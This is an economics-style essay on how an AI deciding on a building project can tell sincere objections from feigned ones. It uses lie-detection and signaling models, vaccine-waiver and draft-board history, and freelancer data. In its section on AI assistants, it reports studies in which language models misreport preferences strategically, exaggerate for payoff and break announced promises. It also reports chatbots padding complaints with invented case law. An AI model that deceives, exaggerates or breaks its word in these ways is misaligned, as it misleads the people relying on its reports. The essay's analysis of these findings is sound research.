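Below the threshold, the association lies more as detection improves, which exactly cancels the improvement. It gets its way on two-thirds of projects, and half of those wins are undeserved. The AI does no better than if it ignored the association. Above the threshold, better detection helps the AI and hurts the association. In the town, where a fifth of the possible objectors have a grievance, the formula gives a threshold of 75%. The earlier figure of 77.5% is slightly higher because the town's check also flags some sincere objections.

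People with real grievances fare much better when objectors can commit to limiting their lying. The AI heeds all of the association's unflagged objections because the association limits its own lying. A resident who objects only once can't credibly promise to do the same. Once she knows that the project won't harm her, she will feign an objection whenever doing so benefits her, so the AI ignores most unflagged objections from residents like her, including sincere ones.

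A group may also be only partly able to keep to its strategy. Using the same values of μ and *t*, Min and Ederer consider a sender whose commitment holds a third of the time. The AI becomes worse off as the catch rate rises past 25%. Below 25%, it cannot trust unflagged objections enough to act on them, but it still learns something from the lies the check exposes. Above 25%, unflagged objections become just credible enough for the group to exploit, and the AI loses what it had gained.

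Min and Ederer show that when false alarms are rare and the catch rate is below the threshold, false alarms make the association worse off without making the AI any better off. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the association would get its way 60% of the time instead of 67%.

In practice, some false alarms would come from honest mistakes. In Min and Ederer's model, a lie is a claim that doesn't match the facts, and the sender always knows the facts. A check that worked this way would also flag a resident who misread the plans. She believes what she says, so she isn't lying under the definition in Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019).

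Min and Ederer reach an even bleaker conclusion for cases where harm comes in three or more degrees. A committed sender can then cancel out a check of any strength, because detecting a false claim no longer reveals the truth. For example, an association might claim moderate harm both when the harm is severe and when there is none. Even if the AI catches the lie, it can't determine from that alone which is the case.

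An AI might instead heed objections by default, as it would if it thought the association was 60% likely to have a grievance before hearing from it. The check then exposes enough lies to make a difference only if its strength exceeds (μ − *t*) / (μ(1 − *t*)), which is one-third when μ is 0.6 and *t* is 1/2. Below that threshold, the association can send the same message whether or not it has a grievance, and the AI still has no reason to stop heeding it.

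This assumes that the association has to make a claim. If it can stay silent and still be heeded, it will. An AI that presumes people are sincere, as the EEOC tells employers to do, can therefore benefit from a lie detector only if it asks objectors for their reasons, because a bare "I object" contains no claim to check. Even then, objectors may learn to give reasons too vague to be false.

### When detection makes people more honest

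Other models reach the opposite conclusion, mainly because liars in those models have something to lose. In the town, a resident with no grievance gets nothing whether she stays quiet or the AI catches her lying, so if she is caught, she has lost only the effort of inventing a story. The same is true of Min and Ederer's association when it has no grievance.

In *Communication with Detectable Deceit*, Dziuda and Salas (2018) model a sender whose case can range from weak to strong. The sender wants as favourable a response as possible and can't commit to a strategy. As Sadakane and Tam (2022) describe the result in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, only senders with the weakest cases lie in equilibrium, and they claim to have some of the strongest. The others tell the truth because a sender who gets caught lying looks like one of the weakest.

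Suppose that a moderately harmed resident would get 10 for an honest objection and 20 for a successful claim of severe harm, that making up a story costs 3, and that the AI pays nothing to anyone it catches lying. If the check catches 20% of lies, exaggerating brings in 13 on average after that cost, so she exaggerates. If it catches 60%, exaggerating brings in only 5, so she tells the truth. In this example, the better check makes moderately harmed residents honest but doesn't deter unharmed ones, who also net 5 on average by lying and would get nothing for telling the truth.

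Dziuda and Salas's model has other equilibria, and they needed extra assumptions about how the receiver interprets unexpected messages to single out this one. The absence of commitment can't fully explain why their result differs from Min and Ederer's, because the town's residents can't commit either, yet they feign more objections as the check improves from 20% to 60%.

*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) shows that even a weak lie detector can make everyone honest if the two sides want similar things. Suppose residents object to a building to change its size, not to get money. The AI can choose any reduction from 0 (no change) to 1 (cancellation). A resident's true harm justifies a reduction of 0.5, but she would like 0.6.

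If she tells the truth, she ends up 0.1 short of the 0.6 she wants, whereas she gets all of it if she exaggerates and isn't caught. Suppose the check catches 25% of lies, and the AI responds to a caught lie by leaving the plan unchanged, which puts her 0.6 short. If her dissatisfaction equals the square of the shortfall, it is 0.01 when she tells the truth and averages 0.09 when she lies. She therefore tells the truth, even though the check misses most lies.

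Balbuzanov proves that complete honesty is impossible if the sender's preferred outcome is more than a quarter of the scale beyond the receiver's. Cash buyouts exceed this limit because an objector always prefers more money. An AI that responds to objections by changing its plans may therefore get more honest objections than one that offers objectors money, even if both use the same sincerity check.

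Getting every resident to be honest also requires some strange threats. If an unharmed resident wants to shrink the building by only 0.1, leaving the plan unchanged barely punishes her for lying. To deter her, the AI would have to threaten to shrink the building by much more than she wants, and she might not believe it would damage its own project over a small lie.

A very good detector can also undermine honesty in this model. If people must make precise claims and the AI catches nearly every lie, someone who would like its response to a caught lie can lie to get that response. Balbuzanov finds that complete honesty is possible at some intermediate catch rates and at 100%, but not at rates slightly below 100%. Letting people make vague claims removes this problem.

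In Sadakane and Tam's model, a receiver must pay to inspect each claim, and some lying has to continue because otherwise inspection wouldn't be worth the cost. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, what she learns from inspections is worth only as much as she spends on them, so her whole benefit comes from people who tell the truth because she might inspect their claims.

They also find that, at the same cost, learning only that a claim is false can work better than learning the exact truth. A receiver who learns the truth treats a liar just as she would have treated an honest person in the same position, so being caught leaves the liar no worse off than honesty would have. This is a problem for an AI that cuts each exaggerated objection down to its true size, which seemed the ideal response to the resident who exaggerated three weeks of dust. In the example with moderate harm,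 a caught exaggerator would then get 10 instead of nothing. At a catch rate of 60%, exaggerating would bring her 14 on average, or 11 after the cost of the story. That is more than the 10 she would get by being honest, so she would exaggerate.

Evidence from politics is mixed. Sadakane and Tam cite studies that found politicians lied less when fact-checkers were watching. Min and Ederer point out that Donald Trump's rate of false claims rose during his first term even as fact-checking increased, though many other things changed at the same time. These findings may not apply to residents objecting to an AI, because politicians speak in public and have reputations to protect, while a resident may object only once.

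Penalties can also fall on honest people if the check makes mistakes. The models of Balbuzanov and of Sadakane and Tam rule this out by assuming that the check never flags a true claim. With a false discount rate of 10%, the AI would sometimes penalize people who had been harmed. If the penalty deterred all feigned objections, every objection the check flagged would be sincere.

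## How objectors learn to appear sincere

A resident whose feigned objection fails the AI's check can revise it instead of dropping it. If the AI looks for details that someone could verify, she can add dates and the names of neighbours. If it tests her well water, she can complain instead that the noise will ruin her sleep, which nobody can test. She can also copy the words of someone the project really will harm. The lie-detection models in the previous section mostly leave these options out, because in them the chance of catching a lie is fixed and people choose only whether to lie.

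### What coaching does to the check

Suppose someone in the town sells coaching for 3, and it cuts the share of feigned objections that the check catches from 60% to 20%. A feigned objection brings in 8 on average without coaching and 16 with it, or 13 after the fee, so all 20 feigners pay. On average, the AI then accepts 16 feigned objections and 4.5 sincere ones. Buyouts cost 410 instead of 250, and the project has 40 left over instead of 200. With the check and coaching, 78% of the accepted objections are feigned, compared with 80% if the AI believed everyone.

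These figures leave out the effort of inventing a story. If that effort counts as a loss of 12, as it did at first, a resident loses 4 by lying without coaching and gains 1 by lying with it, so coaching also makes lying worthwhile again for people whom the check had deterred. The example also assumes that the AI keeps paying for every objection that passes the check, unlike the more sceptical AI in the previous section.

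A harmed resident wouldn't pay 3 for coaching, even if it guaranteed that the AI would believe her. The check wrongly doubts her 10% of the time, so she loses only 2 on average without a coach. Only feigners hire the coach in this town, so an AI that could recognise coaching would have strong evidence of feigning. This holds only because the check rarely doubts honest people. Human judges disbelieve about 39% of true statements. At that rate, a harmed resident would lose 7.8 on average, and she would pay 3 for coaching that halved the risk, since it would save her 3.9. Coaching becomes weaker evidence of feigning as a check doubts honest people more often.

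### Lies that nobody can expose

Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, tested whether people choose their lies to avoid exposure. In each round, a participant playing a project manager saw three cards, each with an even chance of carrying a star. He told an investor how many stars he had, truthfully or not, and she decided whether to invest her 100 tokens. The computer then turned over one of his cards. If she had invested, she ended up with 300 tokens for a star and 30 for a blank. The manager earned 230 if she invested and 30 if she didn't, whatever the card showed.

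The card could expose only some lies. If a manager with no stars claimed three, any card would prove that he had lied. If he claimed two, no card could disprove it, because an honest manager with two stars would also hold a blank card.

The game lasted 27 rounds. In one version, 84 people changed partners every round, and in the other, 78 people kept the same partner. The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each kind of lie when their cards made it possible.

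| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | Changing partners | Fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming three stars with none | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Claiming three stars with one | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Claiming three stars with two | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Claiming one or two stars with fewer | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

About 31% of announcements by managers with fixed partners were false, compared with 50% when partners changed. But almost all of the difference came from a drop in lies that a card could expose. The drop in safe lies, which no card could expose, was small and could easily be chance. Among liars with fixed partners, 47.4% told only safe lies and announced three stars only when they had them, compared with 8.6% of liars with changing partners.

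Managers with fixed partners had good reason to be careful. After a card exposed a lie, their investors invested in the next round only 16% of the time, compared with 63% after an equally bad result that exposed no lie. Managers who stuck to safe lies earned an average of 202.6 tokens a round, while the other liars earned 172.1. When partners changed, sticking to safe lies brought no such advantage.

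Knowing whom they were dealing with barely helped investors, who earned 154.5 tokens with fixed partners and 152.3 with changing ones. They would have earned about 165 if they had known the truth. But when Tergiman and Villeval stopped managers from sending any message, investors earned only 137.4. Investors did better with messages from managers who often lied than with no messages, mainly because managers who admitted to having few stars were usually telling the truth.

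An AI that deals with the same residents on project after project, and remembers whose claims turned out false, is in a similar position to an investor with a fixed partner. It should expect fewer false claims about wells, but roughly as many about noise as before. This would hurt people with real complaints about noise. Suppose that 3 of the 5 harmed residents fear for their wells and 2 for their sleep. If all 20 residents feigning harm complain about noise, every complaint about a well is sincere, but only 2 of the 22 complaints about noise are.

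Good records might help the AI more than they helped the investors. A manager who claimed two stars whenever he had fewer than three would make that claim about 88% of the time, compared with 38% for an honest manager. Investors hardly reacted to such patterns. An AI could calculate them, but it would need many objections from the same person, and most residents may object only once or twice. In the game, investing also paid off on average whatever the manager said, so a lie did the investor little harm, which made lying unusually tempting.

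### Borrowed letters

In 2021, many American employers required workers to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Under federal law, they had to accommodate sincere religious objections unless this caused undue hardship, so a worker's job could depend on a written statement of belief. For *Online pastors, form letters*, the Los Angeles Times obtained more than 2,200 pages of records about religious waivers from four public employers in California. In most of the requests its reporters read, workers had copied letters from the websites of churches, legal groups and organizations that charged fees. One site charged $195 for a package that included a letter signed by a pastor. It also advertised a class on what to say if an employer noticed that a request came from the internet.

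One of the emails in the records came from a hospital worker who thought it immoral to use aborted fetuses in developing vaccines, but did not "feel wise enough" to answer the questions on the exemption form. A lawyer at Liberty Counsel, a conservative legal group, sent back five paragraphs to paste in if they correctly stated the worker's beliefs, and asked the worker not to reveal where they came from. The paragraphs also objected to any other medicine with a similar connection to abortion, an objection the worker hadn't raised. People then forwarded the emails until they reached an employee of the Orange County Sheriff's Department. The hospital worker seems to have been sincere, but the statement would read the same if someone without those beliefs submitted it.

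Advocacy groups also knew that copied letters could arouse suspicion. First Liberty Institute's *Religious Liberty Protection Kit for Vaccines* (2021) contained sample requests for Protestants, Catholics, Muslims, Jews and members of the armed forces. The institute asked readers whose sincere beliefs matched a sample to put it into their own words, because employers might be more receptive to a request that didn't look "cookie-cutter". The Catholic sample also included a reply to the obvious challenge that Church authorities had declared the vaccines morally acceptable. This advice is useful to a believer who has trouble writing, but it would also help an insincere worker get past an employer who searches for identical letters.

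Original wording had become a sign of sincerity, and at least one applicant pointed to it. According to the Los Angeles Times, an Orange County deputy sheriff wrote that it would have been easy to download a template, "but that's not who I am", a sentence that anyone else could also copy.

Employers who doubted a request could make a "limited factual inquiry", such as asking the worker to explain how the policy conflicted with her beliefs. An employment lawyer told the newspaper that some employers were reluctant to ask, and refusing a request risked a lawsuit. A hospital chain in Arkansas asked applicants to attest that they would also avoid a list of common medicines, including aspirin and Tylenol, because researchers had used fetal cells in developing them. This might stop someone who had never thought about the matter. But a worker who had pasted in Liberty Counsel's statement had already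 said much the same thing, and she risked little by signing unless the employer later checked.

None of this shows how many objectors were insincere. Dorit Reiss, a law professor who studies vaccine policy, told the newspaper that many people had probably decided against the vaccine first and then looked for a convincing reason. She also said form letters can help devout people express complicated views. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, saw nothing inherently dishonest in asking clergy or lawyers for help.

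A form letter is weak evidence of insincerity if sincere people use it almost as often as insincere ones. Suppose 16 of the town's 20 feigners and 3 of its 5 harmed residents send one. Then 84% of the form letters are feigned, compared with 80% of all objections, so the AI learns very little from seeing a form letter. If it ignored every form letter, it would turn away most of the harmed residents.

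The public was sceptical of religious objections to COVID-19 vaccines anyway. In Pew Research Center's *Americans skeptical about religious objections to COVID-19 vaccines, but oppose employer mandates* (2022), a survey of 10,441 adults, two-thirds said that most people who claimed a religious objection were using religion as an excuse, and only 31% thought that most were sincere. Even among white evangelical Protestants, 52% doubted them. Respondents were guessing at strangers' motives, and those who disagreed with the objectors may have been quicker to doubt them.

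Many of the doubters still didn't want employers to act on their doubts. 65% of adults said that employers should let religious objectors keep their jobs without a vaccine, including 37% who also thought most objectors were making excuses. If people feel the same way about an AI's decisions, they may agree that many objections are feigned and still oppose discounting them. But vaccine objectors risked losing their jobs, whereas a resident whose objection the AI ignores loses a payment of 20 or has to put up with the harm.

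### Counseling for draft boards

American draft boards faced the same problem decades earlier. A man who claimed to be a conscientious objector had to persuade his local board that he sincerely opposed war. In *United States v. Evans* (1970), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called a claimant's sincerity "purely a subjective question". Stephen Evans had asked for the objector's form after he had been ordered to report for induction. His local board and an appeal board both refused his claim.

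During the Vietnam War, the Central Committee for Conscientious Objectors trained hundreds of volunteers, who advised as many as 10,000 young men on their choices. It had published a handbook for objectors since 1952 and described its counseling as non-directive, meaning that counselors did not tell men what to decide. Local groups did similar work. The archives of the Greensboro History Museum, for example, include a manual for draft counselors, a primer on draft law and a circular for training sessions.

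In a law review note written during Nixon's presidency, Paul M. Petigrow discussed a regulation that barred lawyers from representing men before draft boards. Such a rule makes preparation more important, since the man has to speak for himself. Field reported in *Problems of Proof in Conscientious Objector Cases* that in 1971 Congress required boards to give a man written reasons for a refusal if he asked. Reasons help an honest man appeal, but counselors who collect enough of them can also work out what persuades a board. An AI that explains why it doubts an objection would give coaches the same kind of information.

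Counselors still advise possible objectors to prepare early. A Unitarian Universalist Association brochure recommends starting now, because a history of expressing their views will significantly help their claims if the draft returns. A man who follows this advice out of conviction ends up with much the same file as one who follows it as a precaution, although keeping up a pretence for years takes more effort than copying a letter.

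The law also gave some sincere people a reason to pretend. An objector must oppose "war in any form" to qualify, according to a counseling guide from PLRC. A man who sincerely believed that the Vietnam War was wrong, but would have fought in another war, could qualify only by overstating his objection and claiming to oppose all war. Vaccine exemptions had a similar effect because the law protected religious beliefs but not personal or political ones. An AI that accepts only certain kinds of complaint would give people the same reason to pretend. If it compensates residents for damage to their health but not for a spoiled view, someone who hates the look of the building may start to report headaches.

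### When an AI assistant writes the objection

The coach in the town charged 3, but an AI assistant can write a convincing objection for almost nothing, which may attract more feigners. With the original check, the AI could receive up to 44 feigned objections before the buyouts cost more, on average, than the project is worth. Coaching lowers that limit to 22. The town already has 20 feigners, so 3 more would exceed it.

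Harmed residents may use the same assistant as feigners, and then the wording no longer distinguishes the two groups. Suppose the assistant writes 20 feigned objections and 5 sincere ones, and the check flags 20% of everything it writes. On average, 16 feigned objections and 4 sincere ones pass. The check has rejected one harmed resident's objection, and the share of sincere objections among those that remain is the same as before.

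An assistant might also misstate a user's preferences without being asked to. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for applicants to jobs, high schools and nurseries. Each model received its applicant's true ranking of five places and could submit any ranking. The paper compares two of these markets with an earlier experiment on people. Under deferred acceptance, a matching rule that never rewards applicants for misreporting, the models submitted the true ranking 95% of the time in those two markets, compared with about 55% for people. Under a variant that occasionally rewards misreporting, the figures were 87% for the models and about 70% for people.

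The models behaved very differently under the Boston rule, which Boston once used to assign school places. Each school first admits applicants who ranked it first, so someone who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find her second choice already full. Applicants can therefore do better by ranking a safer school first. The models often did this, and those that misreported their preferences often got a better place than they would have had if everyone had been honest.

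The town's rule is more like the Boston rule than deferred acceptance, because a resident can gain money by feigning an objection. The experiment suggests that assistants would be honest if honesty were the best strategy under the AI's rule, and might not be otherwise. However, listing a safe school first is a milder act than inventing an illness, and a model might do the first but refuse to do the second. The models also had every other applicant's preferences, whereas a resident's assistant would have to guess how the AI and the neighbours would act.

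In another experiment, models exaggerated in a way that was easy to correct. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) showed a model a number between 0 and 1 and asked it to message a receiver who wanted to know the number. The model's payoff was highest if the receiver guessed slightly too high. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, generally reported the true number plus the overshoot that maximized their payoff. When that overshoot was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A receiver who knew the overshoot could subtract it to recover the true number, so the exaggeration would gain the models nothing.

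In theory, a sender in this position does better to be vague, for example by saying only that the number is in the upper half. The models rarely did so unprompted. But when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals to divide the scale into, the reasoning models chose a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. So these models could be strategically vague when someone suggested it, and a coach or a carefully written prompt could make the same suggestion to a resident's assistant.

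If assistants overstated every harm by the same amount, the AI could subtract that amount from each claim, but only if it knew which objections came from an assistant. A resident who wrote her own honest account would lose part of her compensation if the AI applied the same correction to her.

Models can also break their own promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models in a strategic game. Each was told that it had publicly announced a move and should maximise its own outcome, and then it chose what to do. The paper counted lies in 56.6% of cases on average, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Breaking a promise is different from misreporting a preference, but an AI that buys out objections also relies on promises, such as a resident's promise not to object again under another pretext.

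A closer test would measure whether a model misreports when doing so is to its advantage. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed such a test for elections in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*. It compares a model's ballot with every other ballot the model could have cast, but they have not yet reported how models perform. None of these studies involved asking an assistant to write an objection that its user didn't believe.

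An assistant that files objections by itself also makes it less clear whose sincerity the AI should judge. Suppose a resident tells her assistant to look after her interests, and it claims on her behalf that the project will cause severe harm. She never reads the claim, so she hasn't lied, but the objection isn't sincere because she doesn't believe the harm will be as severe as stated. The AI could ask her directly whether the claim is true, but she may ask her assistant what to answer.

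## When objectors pay to be believed

When a convincing objection takes almost no effort to write, the AI could ask objectors for something harder to provide. This helps only if sincere people provide it and feigners don't. A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because it is harder for a false claimant than for a true one. The standard economic account of such signals comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which considers employers who can't see how productive applicants are but can see how much education they have.

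In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive ones are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but a unit of it costs the first group 1 and the second group only 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75, so only the more productive workers get the education. Employers who expect educated workers to be more productive are then right. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would sort the workers equally well, but higher ones would waste more of the productive workers' money.

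Now suppose the AI asks objectors for *n* units of some costly act. Each unit costs a sincere objector *a* and a feigner *b*, and being believed is worth *V* to both. The act separates them only if

*n* × *a* < *V* < *n* × *b*.

Someone feigning an objection will also perform an act meant to show sincerity if the prize outweighs the burden on her, while a sincere person will stop objecting if the act is more of a burden to her than the prize is worth.

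*Signaling, Screening, and Information*, which sets out a general version of the model, counts psychic costs as well as monetary ones. Signing a declaration is easy for someone who believes it, but unpleasant for someone who doesn't and hates lying. That might deter some of the town's residents from feigning an objection, but the people most willing to feign one probably mind signing least.

### Fees that show wealth instead of belief

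Suppose the AI charges a non-refundable fee of 15 to lodge an objection. A rich resident with no grievance pays the fee, collects 20 and keeps 5. A poor resident whom the noise will keep awake has no savings, and borrowing the 15 would cost her another 6. She would spend 21 to get 20, so she doesn't object. The fee deters the sincere objector but not the insincere one, and an AI that treats payment as proof of sincerity would believe the rich resident.

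Changing the fee doesn't solve the problem. Any fee below 20 leaves the rich feigner with a profit, and a fee above 20 isn't worth paying even for someone the project harms. Paying is no more costly for a feigner than for a sincere objector, so the fee can't meet Spence's condition that a signal be more costly to fake than to send sincerely.

Asking for effort is better only if people can't buy it. *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling* (Li and Qiu, 2023) gives examples of signals that partly reflect a person's resources. Students with tutors need less effort to reach a given test score, and firms with little cash have to borrow to make a stronger bid. In the town, a rich person making an insincere objection could hire a consultant to prepare her evidence, while a harmed resident who works nights might lose wages preparing her own.

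A deposit that objectors lose only if the AI's check flags them would cost feigners more on average than sincere objectors, because the check flags feigners more often. The original check flags 60% of feigned objections and 10% of sincere ones, and without a deposit a feigner expects to gain 8. A deposit of 14 turns this into an expected loss of 0.4, while a harmed resident still expects to gain 16.6. But she has to raise the 14 first, and one time in ten she loses it as well as her compensation. The deposit also works only if the check stays accurate. If feigners can pay 3 for coaching that cuts the catch rate to 20%, the deposit has to exceed 65 to deter them, which is more than three times the buyout and an amount few poor residents could put up.

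### Longer service in place of an examination

West Germany required objectors to give up extra time, which they couldn't pay someone else to do for them. Its constitution protected men who refused armed service for reasons of conscience, but until the end of 1983 an applicant had to convince a committee at a hearing that his reasons were genuine. A federal government report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1985) describes the reform that followed. From 1 January 1984, most men who had not yet served could apply in writing, with a life history, a personal statement of their motives and a police certificate. Their civilian service grew from 16 months to 20, while basic military service lasted 15. Soldiers, reservists and men who already had call-up papers or a warning of short-notice call-up still faced a hearing. These groups had previously made up 15% to 20% of applicants.

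The government treated a man's willingness to serve longer as the main test of his sincerity. It didn't think a written statement was enough.

The extra months were the same for everyone, but they could still separate the two groups because exemption was worth more to a sincere man. A pacifist escaped training to kill, whereas a man who merely preferred hospital work to barracks gained some comfort. Spence's condition therefore has to compare what each person gives up with what success is worth to that person. Otherwise the extra months would seem to fail it, as a cash fee does. In the town, success brings everyone the same 20 in cash, so asking all objectors to give up the same amount of time wouldn't distinguish them. It might if the AI offered quieter machinery instead of money, since only people who would hear the machinery would give up much time to get it.

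Applications fell sharply in the first year of the reform. The figures for 1977 to 1984 come from the government's report, and the 1988 figure comes from *Kriegsdienstverweigerung und Zivildienst in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (Kuhlmann and Lippert, 1991), a study by the German armed forces' social science institute.

| Year | Applications | Procedure for most applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 69,969 | A written declaration was enough for about four and a half months |
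| 1978 | 39,698 | Hearing |
| 1982 | 59,776 | Hearing, 16 months of civilian service |
| 1983 | 68,334 | Hearing, with longer service about to begin |
| 1984 | 43,875 | Written application, 20 months of civilian service |
| 1988 | 77,044 | Written application, 20 months of civilian service |

The 1984 total was 26.6% below that of 1982, but the longer service doesn't explain the whole drop. Men who applied by 30 June 1983 kept the 16-month term, and campaign groups urged them to hurry. Some parents applied on behalf of their infant sons. As a result, many men who would otherwise have applied in 1984 had already done so.

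The reform removed another reason to feign an objection. When it began, about 101,000 applications were awaiting a final decision. A student could apply just to postpone his service, and might escape it altogether if the case lasted long enough. Under the new procedure, officials decided a complete application in about a month on average, and the government created thousands of extra places so it could call up recognised objectors promptly. It also made civilian service less comfortable by cutting administrative posts from 6,071 in January 1982 to 2,764 in June 1985. Ending the hearing had the opposite effect, because it made applying easier.

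The fall didn't last. In the first half of 1985, applications were only 14% below their level in the first half of 1982, and by 1988 they had passed the 1977 peak. Kuhlmann and Lippert connect the figures for 1984 to 1987 with the public argument over stationing missiles and the peace movement. They doubt that a planned extension to 24 months was the main reason for the 1988 increase, because applications reached 77,342 in 1989, after the government had dropped the plan.

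These totals don't show how many applicants were sincere, because officials had almost stopped asking. By mid-1985, according to the Bundesregierung, the civilian service office had recognised 41,483 men and referred only 16 to a committee because it doubted them. Eleven of the 16 had recently shown a particular interest in serving in the armed forces. Kuhlmann and Lippert put the overall approval rate at about half or less from 1970 until the reform, about 80% in 1985 and 96% near the end of 1987. The new procedure must have wrongly discounted very few sincere objections, but in exchange, each sincere objector had to serve four months longer than before.

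Four states and 196 Social Democratic members of parliament challenged the longer civilian service in the Federal Constitutional Court, pointing out that under the constitution civilian service may not last longer than military service. The court upheld the law on 24 April 1985. It compared the 20 months of civilian service with the legal maximum for military service, which was 24 months including reserve exercises, rather than with the 15 months that conscripts first served.

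Two of the eight judges dissented. They agreed that serving one-third longer could be evidence of a genuine decision of conscience, but thought that parliament would first have to clarify the constitution. Leder explains in *Kriegsdienstverweigerung aus Gewissensgründen und staatliche Selbstbehauptung* that they also criticised the rule that an objector must reject every use of weapons between states. In their view, people make decisions of conscience about particular situations. The rule, like its American counterpart, excluded men who opposed only some wars, however long they were willing to serve.

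### Why cheap drafting makes proof more expensive

An AI can hardly demand months of service from someone who wants 20 for a noisy summer. It is more likely to ask for paperwork, such as a week's diary of when a resident sleeps, which windows she opens and what already wakes her. Suppose a sincere objector finds the diary only as burdensome as losing 8, because she mostly writes down what happens. A feigner finds it as burdensome as losing 22, because she has to invent a week consistent with the AI's other information. A prize of 20 is worth the effort only to the sincere objector, so one diary is enough to separate them.

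Drafting tools then cut these costs to 3 and 4. A tool can turn a few honest notes into a full diary, and it can invent a plausible diary almost as easily. The table shows each person's gain from objecting, minus the cost of the proof.

| | Units required | Sincere objector gains | Feigner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drafting tools | 1 | 12 | −2 |
| With drafting tools | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| With drafting tools | 5 | 5 | 0 |
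| With drafting tools | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| With drafting tools | 7 | −1 | −8 |

A feigner breaks even at five units of writing, so the AI must require six to deter her. The sincere objector then spends 18 of her 20 on being believed. If the AI required seven units, she would stop objecting too. She now spends more than twice as much on writing as before, even though writing has become easier for everyone.

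The problem isn't low cost as such. If the tools had cut both costs to a tenth, to 0.8 and 2.2, the AI could have asked for ten units, which would still have cost a sincere objector 8 and a feigner 22. What hurts sincere people is that the tools help feigners more, which brings the two costs closer together. If the AI could ask for fractions of a unit, the least a sincere person would have to spend is just over

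*V* × *a*/*b*,

which rises from about 7.3 to 15. If the two costs became equal, no amount of paperwork would separate the groups.

The AI might not notice the damage if it looked only at its own accounts. Both before and after the tools become available, it receives 5 objections, pays out 100 and has 350 left from the project. But the harmed residents keep 60 of that 100 before the tools and only 10 after. If each payment of 20 was meant to make up for a harm worth 20, each harmed resident now bears nine-tenths of the harm.

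Suppose the AI tries to fix this by adding the cost of the proof to each payment. This also makes feigning more rewarding, so the AI must demand more proof. A feigner now stays away only if *n* × *b* exceeds 20 + *n* × *a*, so *n* must exceed 20/(*b* − *a*). Before the tools, two units are enough, and the AI pays each harmed resident 36, or 180 in total. With the tools, it needs 21 units and must pay each of them 83, or 415 in total. Of that, 315 covers paperwork, and the project has 35 left.

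The AI could also try to reduce the waste by asking for proof only from people it is about to pay. Li and Qiu show why this can backfire when people compete for a limited prize. In their example, two people want a prize worth 1, and each is equally likely to have a weak or a strong claim. Without spending anything, a person with a strong claim can score 0.5 and a person with a weak claim scores 0. Raising either score costs half the square of the increase.

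If everyone who says their claim is strong must show proof, a required score of 1 deters people with weak claims from bluffing. If only the likely winner must show proof, bluffing costs less on average because a bluffer spends nothing unless she is about to win. The required score then has to rise to about 1.15 to deter her. People with strong claims spend an average of 0.16 on proof instead of 0.125, even though they sometimes spend nothing. Li and Qiu prove that the same holds for a broad class of costs. Their model is a better fit for an AI that can afford only a few buyouts than for one that pays everybody who qualifies.

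### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

The costs of 3 and 4 are invented, but there is good evidence that AI has weakened at least one signal based on writing. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online tasks. Workers sent 2.7 million applications for these jobs between January 2021 and July 2024, each with an asking price and a short written proposal. The sample includes applications from before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

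Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted the job, using nine questions such as whether the worker had clearly read the advertisement and understood how complex the task was. If a proposal was nearly identical to another by the same worker, they gave it no credit for tailoring. They also measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the advertisement and her application.

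Before ChatGPT, well-tailored proposals worked much as Spence's model predicts. Workers who spent more time on a proposal tailored it better, and those who wrote better-tailored proposals were more likely to complete the job. Employers valued tailoring enough that scoring one standard deviation higher on it improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when asking prices averaged about $149.

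After ChatGPT's release, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to involve less effort. Workers used that tool for only 14% of the later applications, but Galdin and Silbert couldn't see who was using ChatGPT or other outside software.

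Some of the change may have come from employers reading each application less carefully, since the average job attracted 63 applications in the later period, up from 29. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers were hardly worse off, because they also paid lower wages. As in the town, most of the loss fell on the people who could no longer prove themselves.

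A freelancer's proposal is evidence of ability, while an objection is supposed to be evidence of belief, and the two kinds of evidence may not weaken at the same rate. A worker who can't do the job may reveal that by misunderstanding it, but a resident needs no special skill to describe a bad night's sleep. Employers also find out whether the worker finishes the job. An AI may never find out whether an objector was sincere, so it could take much longer to notice that its paperwork test had stopped working.

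### Longer complaints to British public bodies

The closest evidence on objections comes from Britain, where public bodies say AI has made complaints longer and more common. According to TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer*, a summary of a 2026 Guardian report, complaints used to take research and time, which filtered out spurious ones. A senior caseworker for a Labour MP told the Guardian that half of the emails her office receives involve AI.

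According to Media Drum World, in another summary of the same reporting, Deborah Evans, chief executive of Lawyers in Local Government, said that complaints to councils used to run to about two pages and that most are now around ten times as long. The longest she knew of was about 200 pages. The complaints concern ordinary matters such as missed bin collections and planning objections, but chatbots tend to present them as legal claims, sometimes with foreign or invented case law. An adviser to employers said that many of the AI-written letters his clients receive exaggerate minor incidents and leave out what the writer wants.

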